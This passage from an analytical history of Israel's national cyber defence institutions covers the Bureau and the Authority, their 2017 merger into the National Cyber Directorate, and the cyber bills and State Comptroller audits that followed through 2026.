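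The bodies that moved included the electricity and water companies, the railways, the stock exchange and the central bank. Nine telecommunications companies, including Bezeq, Cellcom and Partner, stayed with the Shin Bet. In 2022 NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, still listed Bezeq and a submarine cable operator under the Shin Bet. This exception is hard to reconcile with Matania's argument that the state had to protect connected systems together, because the bodies that moved depend on the telecommunications companies' networks.

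In the week of the vote, members of the Knesset's cyber subcommittee warned that the planned laws would not protect Israel's democratic process from a hack like the one on the Democratic National Committee in the United States (Harkov, 2016, *Israel not protected from DNC-style hacks under new Cybersecurity laws*).

### The three layers

Explaining these arrangements to Opall-Rome, Matania said that planners usually begin by asking who the enemy is, what technology is coming and how to defend critical infrastructure, but that these questions had not led the Bureau to a strategy. Cyberspace has no border where the state can stop an attacker, and no single technology can separate good traffic from bad. Organisations are therefore the "digital frontier", and much of the defence has to happen inside them.

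The Bureau's strategy divided this work into three layers. The Israel National Cyber Directorate's *Israel National Cyber Security Strategy in Brief* (2017) defines them by their goals and by what the state does in each:

- **Robustness** is an organisation's ability to keep working despite everyday threats. The organisation does most of the work, while the state regulates, advises and offers incentives. Matania compared it to washing one's hands and getting vaccinated.
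- **Resilience** is the ability to deal with particular attacks, stop them spreading and limit the damage. The Authority leads this layer through the CERT, which Matania likened to a health system with its hospitals and disease-control centres.
- **National defence** is a state campaign against determined attackers with ample resources. The Authority manages the defensive side among civilian organisations, while other agencies confront the source of the attack.

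An imaginary dairy company can illustrate how the layers fit together. For robustness, its sector's regulator has told it to keep backups and train its staff, and most of the malicious emails it receives do no harm. Resilience is needed when an employee opens an attachment and the ordering system stops working. The company calls the CERT, which helps it isolate the infected machines, studies the malicious code and warns other food companies. Several of those companies then find the same code, and so does a port. The Authority now treats the incidents as one campaign and coordinates the defence, while the intelligence services try to identify the attacker. If it is a foreign state, the army may retaliate.

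The CERT also depends on the dairy's cooperation. If the dairy's managers hide the attack to protect its reputation, the CERT has nothing to study and the other companies get no warning. The strategy relied largely on encouraging organisations to share information, which required them to trust the Authority.

Matania told Opall-Rome that the first two layers, if built properly, would mitigate 95% of threats. He did not say what he was counting or how he reached the figure. If he was counting individual attacks, 95% is plausible because many are crude, but it is not very informative because the remaining 5% could still do most of the damage. The published strategy makes only the safer claim that robustness repels "most of the attacks".

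Early in 2017 Matania made a more general case for the institution he had helped design. In *Structuring the national cyber defence*, Matania, Yoffe and Goldstein (2017) argued that most countries had gone through three phases in organising their cyber security. The next phase, in their view, was a "Central Cyber Authority", a single civilian body with operational capabilities that would defend national cyberspace and lead the country's efforts.

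In a talk covered in The CyberWire's *Elements of a National Cyber Security Strategy*, Matania said that in most countries, anyone who asks who is responsible for cyber gets "a list", which he thought would not work. Israel's own list in 2016 still included the Bureau, the Authority, the Shin Bet, the sector regulators, the police and the army. The Authority was an improvement, though, because it gave a company under attack one obvious place to call.

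### Attacks and attackers

Matania separated the Authority's work from that of the security services by a rule he described to Opall-Rome as "attacks versus the attackers". The Authority deals with the attack, whether it comes from a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a state. The army and the intelligence services identify the attacker and decide how to respond. In his talk, according to The CyberWire, Matania also said that the police had a role in criminal investigations and that defences should not concentrate on any particular actor because the threat keeps shifting.

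The rule suits the Bureau's earlier case for a civilian agency that helps victims and leaves the culprits to others. It works less well when defenders need to understand the attacker to stop the attack. If the intelligence services know that a group usually breaks into suppliers first, the Authority should check the dairy's suppliers. If the Authority finds the group's code at the port, the intelligence services need to know that too. Even and colleagues asked how Israel would produce a unified intelligence assessment when the Authority received the signs of an attack but the intelligence community knew who was attacking and why. They also wanted the government to define who would issue early warnings and who would be in command.

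Under Resolution 2444, the head of the Authority would lead a forum to coordinate the Authority's work with the defence agencies, and the Authority would consolidate and analyse intelligence. Matania told Opall-Rome that he had liaison officers from the army and the intelligence organisations. These arrangements would help the agencies share information. The resolution's published articles do not empower anyone to settle disagreements about what that information means, though the secret addendum may.

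They could also disagree about what to do. A defender generally wants an intruder out as soon as possible, while an intelligence officer may prefer to watch him for a few days first. In the Knesset hearing, Berko asked who would decide in an attack, since the Authority might want to move to emergency measures while the Shin Bet wanted to wait and trace the attacker. Matania agreed that emergencies were important, but said that the bill concerned only routine guidance to critical organisations and that the government would deal with her question elsewhere.

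## Objections, merger and what became of the design (2016–2026)

In August 2016, four months after the Authority opened, a Knesset subcommittee reported on how Israel had divided responsibility for cyber defence. Its chairman was Avi Dichter, the former Shin Bet head who had led the hearing on critical infrastructure a few weeks earlier. In passages that Even and colleagues quote, the members found Matania's position above the Authority's head "redundant" in practice, because the Authority's head could act without waiting for permission. They were also "not convinced of the need for two independent authoritative bodies" dealing with cyberspace in the Prime Minister's Office.

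The first finding was about operations, and Matania still influenced the Authority's priorities through its work plans. In response to the second, the subcommittee wanted a further look at where the Bureau belonged, but it did not call for a merger. Even and colleagues proposed moving the Bureau towards research, industry and education, and perhaps transferring the Authority to another ministry once it had settled in.

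The subcommittee also wanted to limit the Authority, which it thought should rely on open data and information from the intelligence agencies rather than gather intelligence itself. It wanted the limits that protect individuals from the Shin Bet to apply to the Authority too. It proposed that in wartime the army or the Shin Bet, depending on the conflict, should take charge of the whole cyber effort. In response, Even and colleagues objected that an organisation without daily involvement in civilian defence would struggle to take it over in an emergency.

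In November the State Comptroller, Joseph Shapira, published the audit that had found civilian defence lagging behind the threat. According to The Jerusalem Post, he considered certain critical sectors well protected, which seems too favourable given the delays his auditors had found there. The auditors had finished before the Authority opened, so they were describing the problem it inherited.

### The draft law and the letter of April 2017

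Two years after Resolution 2444, the Bureau and government lawyers still had not agreed on a text for the cyber law ministers had asked for. Outside critical infrastructure, the Authority's work depended on government decisions, which gave it no clear power over private companies.

The Bureau showed a draft to the security agencies, and in late April 2017 Israel's Channel 2 reported that they had written to Netanyahu and his ministers to oppose it. *Cyber Reform in Israel at an Impasse* (Chachko, 2017) lists four signatories: the heads of the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the army's deputy chief of staff and the director general of the Defence Ministry. The Mossad was by then headed by Yossi Cohen, who had sided with the Shin Bet when he was national security adviser.

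The signatories complained that the draft ignored their existing powers and the government resolutions that excluded them from the reform. They also argued that it gave the Authority broad powers without clearly defining its purpose, which could severely harm their own work. They asked the government to scrap the draft and negotiate a new one.

The resolutions supported the first complaint, since Resolution 3611 had excluded the special bodies and Resolution 2444 had preserved the Shin Bet's statutory powers. But the Knesset can override a government resolution by passing a law. The agencies had good reason to demand negotiations, but the resolutions were not evidence that the draft was bad policy.

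Their second complaint is harder to judge because Chachko does not identify the clauses that worried them. They may have feared the conflict that Berko had raised in the Knesset the year before, in which the Authority removes an intruder whom the Shin Bet wants to keep watching.

However, the Authority was already operating and needed a clear legal basis. Chachko warned that without a statute it might take over work that belonged to the security agencies, or that the agencies might refuse to cooperate with it. Two days after the letter became public, Netanyahu's office announced that the Authority had stopped an attack on 120 Israeli institutions, officials and individuals. American and Israeli experts reportedly attributed the attack to Iran. Chachko calls the announcement unusual, and its timing suggests that the office wanted to defend the Authority. The announcement was some evidence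 that the Authority was useful, but it did not show that it needed the powers in the draft.

### Matania's departure and the merger

On 11 December 2017 the Prime Minister's Office said that Matania would leave by the end of the year. Kahan (2017), in *Head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau to Step Down*, gives no reason for Matania's departure. The simplest explanation is that he had almost completed the six years that Resolution 3611 allowed. A spokesperson also said that the office was considering merging the Bureau and the Authority.

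The government approved the merger six days later, in Resolution 3270. The new agency took the name of the old umbrella body, the National Cyber Directorate. Rojkes Dombe (2017) reports in *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units* that Netanyahu brought the proposal to the government and that the Directorate would handle both policy and operations.

On 31 December Netanyahu chose Yigal Unna to lead it, subject to cabinet approval. Unna had spent 29 years in the security services, according to the Embassy of Israel, and had run the Shin Bet's signals intelligence and cyber work from 2014 to 2017. He had joined the Bureau only that June, to head its technologies unit. The Shin Bet had opposed a separate civilian agency, and a senior official from its ranks would now run that agency. Netanyahu cited Unna's experience and gave no sign that he meant the choice as a concession to the Shin Bet.

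Accounts differ on how far the government had planned the merger. In the official version, which iHLS's *Israel is Among Five Global Cyber Powers* repeats, the government had created two arms in 2015 to strengthen each, and the merger completed that policy. Chachko later attributed the merger partly to overlapping authority and bureaucratic redundancy.

Both explanations may be partly right. Resolution 2444 had scheduled a review of the structure for about this time but had not committed ministers to a merger. Matania and two co-authors had argued early in 2017 for a single civilian authority, so he may well have favoured a merger, though nothing in these accounts shows that he proposed it. Chachko's explanation better fits the evidence on why two units were hard to sustain. The subcommittee had identified the redundancy in 2016, and the 2015 resolution had not clearly defined which of the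 Authority's activities came under Matania.

The merger made it clearer who was in charge, but it worsened the conflict of interest in the steering committee on critical infrastructure. Matania had chaired that committee while also approving the Authority's work plans. After the merger, the head of the Directorate chaired the committee and ran the agency whose supervisory work it checked.

### The 2018 bill

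In June 2018 the Prime Minister's Office published a new draft, the Cyber Defence and National Cyber Directorate Bill. Under the bill, as Chachko describes it, the Directorate could demand relevant information from any organisation and enter premises to obtain it. It could give binding instructions to an organisation that was under attack or likely to be attacked. It could also work directly on a compromised network with the organisation's consent or a warrant, with a 24-hour exception for emergencies.

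The draft also provided for a system to collect security information in real time from ministries, critical infrastructure and other bodies. Under certain conditions, the Directorate could also monitor telecommunications companies. Chachko considered this one of the most intrusive parts of the bill, because so much of the country's communication passes through them. Rights advocates and businesses, including Google, objected to government access to private networks and to the central collection of information about companies' weaknesses.

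The drafters included safeguards. The Directorate could use the information only for cyber defence, not for law enforcement or general intelligence, and internal and semi-independent bodies would supervise it. Chachko still thought the threshold for intervention was far too low. She acknowledged that such powers might be necessary, but wrote that the public knew too little about past attacks to tell whether voluntary cooperation would have been enough.

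The security agencies appear to have got much of what they wanted in 2017. The drafters promised not to change the agencies' powers and left the agencies to deal with attackers. They also included a clause that let the Shin Bet assume the Directorate's powers when a threat involved terrorism or espionage. This weakened the Bureau's original argument for keeping the Shin Bet out of companies' systems, because a company that opened its network to the Directorate could not be sure that the Shin Bet would not gain access too.

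The Knesset never took up the bill. Globes' *State Comptroller* (2019) attributes the initial delays largely to an early election and to consultation with lawyers and civil groups, which officials let run well past the legal minimum. Chachko also cites a long political stalemate and then the COVID-19 pandemic.

The consultation gave critics a proper hearing, but the delay also had drawbacks. In his 2019 report, the State Comptroller warned that without a law the Directorate's staff might hold back from steps such as taking computers away for forensic tests. He also found that only some critical infrastructure organisations had followed the Directorate's instructions and that ministries were struggling to guide their sectors. The audit ran from July 2017 to July 2018, covering the last months of Matania's term and the first months of Unna's.

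### The Comptroller's report of June 2026

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, cyberattacks on Israeli organisations grew in number and strength. The Directorate still had no permanent law. It worked with the Shin Bet and the Defence Ministry's security department on emergency regulations and then a temporary law, which took effect that December. The law let the Directorate give binding instructions to providers of digital and data-storage services during severe attacks. The three agencies had disagreed for years over a general power, but they agreed on this narrow one for wartime. The Knesset first passed the law for seven months and repeatedly extended it, and the Directorate had used it several times by the end of August 2024.

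The State Comptroller had begun a new audit in February 2023 and continued it until June 2025. The report came out in June 2026, with some parts withheld for security reasons. Much of the structure from 2015 was still in place. Israel had a single civilian agency under the prime minister, a national CERT and eight sector units inside ministries. The Directorate supervised most critical infrastructure, although the State Comptroller notes that the Shin Bet kept some of it. The auditors' description of who instructs whom shows how uneven the state's powers remained:

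| Organisations | Who guides them on cyber security | Must they comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen critical infrastructure bodies | The Directorate or the Shin Bet | Yes, by law |
| A few dozen ministries and government agencies | The government's cyber unit, Yahav | Yes, by government decision |
| Thousands of organisations in regulated sectors | Eight sector units | Depends on each unit's powers |
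| Hundreds of other essential organisations | Nobody | No |
| Hundreds of thousands of other businesses | Nobody | No, apart from providers covered by the temporary law |

Privacy law still required all of them to protect personal data. The hundreds of essential organisations without a guide were in much the same position as Teva and Osem in 2013. No official could make them prepare for an attack, though they could now call the CERT during one, which was a real improvement.

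The auditors also found some of the sector units seriously weak. Before the war the Directorate had not held intelligence briefings for the units or set up a forum where they could share information. Its guidelines to the units were only recommendations, and it could not check whether the units followed them.

Preparation for a national emergency was also poor. The Directorate had not updated its concept for managing a cyber crisis for many years, although the government had assigned that task to the Bureau in 2011. The concept did not set out the powers of all the agencies involved or how they should work together. The auditors write that Israel held no national cyber drill in the six years before the war began in October 2023, but they also list one in 2018, so the gap was probably closer to five years. The next drill, a tabletop exercise, took place in November 2024, more than a year into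 the war. No minister took part in the national drills of 2018, 2024 or 2025.

Ministers also received little information. From 2020 to June 2025 the Directorate did not send the prime minister and other senior officials the half-yearly reports on the state of protection that the 2002 decision required. The 2016 audit had found the same failure. The steering committee on critical infrastructure did not meet in 2021 or in the first 14 months of the war. From a decade before the war until June 2025, the security cabinet held only one meeting devoted to cyber, in 2018.

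These findings weaken one argument for placing the agency under the prime minister. Direct access may still have helped in disputes between ministries, but it did not ensure that prime ministers took a regular interest in the country's defences or that the agency reported to them on time. Most of the lapses date from after Matania left, and later heads of the Directorate and the governments they served are responsible for them.

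The auditors also sent questionnaires to 21 important organisations. Twenty had at least one gap in their plans for handling incidents before the war, and seven scored 60 or less out of 100 for having the necessary teams and procedures. The Directorate objected that the 21 were not a representative sample and that the auditors had ignored other measures that might make up for a gap. The first objection is sound, and the auditors say the same in their report. The results are good evidence of problems in those organisations, but they don't show how common such problems are across the economy.

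Despite all this, Israel suffered no cyber incident that significantly harmed the economy between October 2023 and June 2025. This is probably the best evidence in the Directorate's favour, but the auditors relied on what the Directorate and the Shin Bet told them, and both agencies had an interest in the answer. The auditors also counted hundreds of incidents in roughly the war's first seven months that could have caused significant damage, and found that the Directorate lacked essential information about them. Without that information, it is hard to know how much Israel owed to good defence and how much to luck or the attackers' limits.

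In May 2024 the Directorate estimated that cyberattacks cost the economy NIS 12 billion a year. The auditors praised its efforts to reduce critical gaps during the war, but in October 2024 Gaby Portnoy, then its head, still considered civilian defence insufficient.

### The 2026 bill

In January 2024 Netanyahu told officials to submit a cyber bill within three months. They published a draft two years later, on 22 January 2026. law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026) counts it as the government's third attempt in recent years. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, praised the preparation behind the draft and described its approach as managed decentralisation, but raised difficulties with it.

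The Israeli government's full bill, *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), followed on 27 May. Under it, the Directorate would promote national policy, advise the prime minister, run the CERT and coordinate defensive operations. This would write the merger into law, with the old Bureau's main policy tasks and the Authority's operational ones in a single agency under the prime minister. The Directorate would exercise its powers independently. The law would not cover the special bodies, which Resolution 3611 had also excluded. The list of these bodies now includes the Directorate itself, so the bill's security duties for other organisations would not apply to it.

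The bill keeps the existing system for critical infrastructure and adds duties for a wider group of "essential organisations". According to *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026), a summary by the Israeli law firm Gornitzky, their main duties would be to meet a basic standard of protection and to report significant attacks to the Directorate and their regulator. Most violations would carry a fine of NIS 640,000, and company officers who failed to supervise compliance could be fined personally. Every other organisation would have a general duty to take reasonable precautions.

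During a severe attack, officials could order an organisation to find, block or contain it. If the organisation did not respond adequately, they could in some cases act on its computers themselves. These powers would apply mainly to essential organisations and digital service providers, so they look narrower than those in the 2018 draft, which covered civilian organisations in general. The bill's sectors include health, transport and food supply. Depending on the detailed criteria, the kind of companies the Bureau and the Shin Bet argued over in 2013 could at last have binding requirements and a regulator to enforce them.

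Sector units in the ministries would do much of the supervising, with professional guidance from the Directorate. The bill would give them legal powers that many lacked, but it could not by itself supply staff and expertise. The State Comptroller urged the Directorate to strengthen the units without waiting for the law to pass.

The Knesset approved the bill at its first reading on 8 June 2026, the day before the Comptroller's report came out. Nobody voted against it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*. The bill then went to the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee, which had to prepare it for two more votes. Before the first reading, Yossi Karadi, who had led the Directorate since May 2025, acknowledged that the war with Iran had delayed the legislation. With elections due in October, The Jerusalem Post expected that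 the Knesset would not pass the law before 2027.
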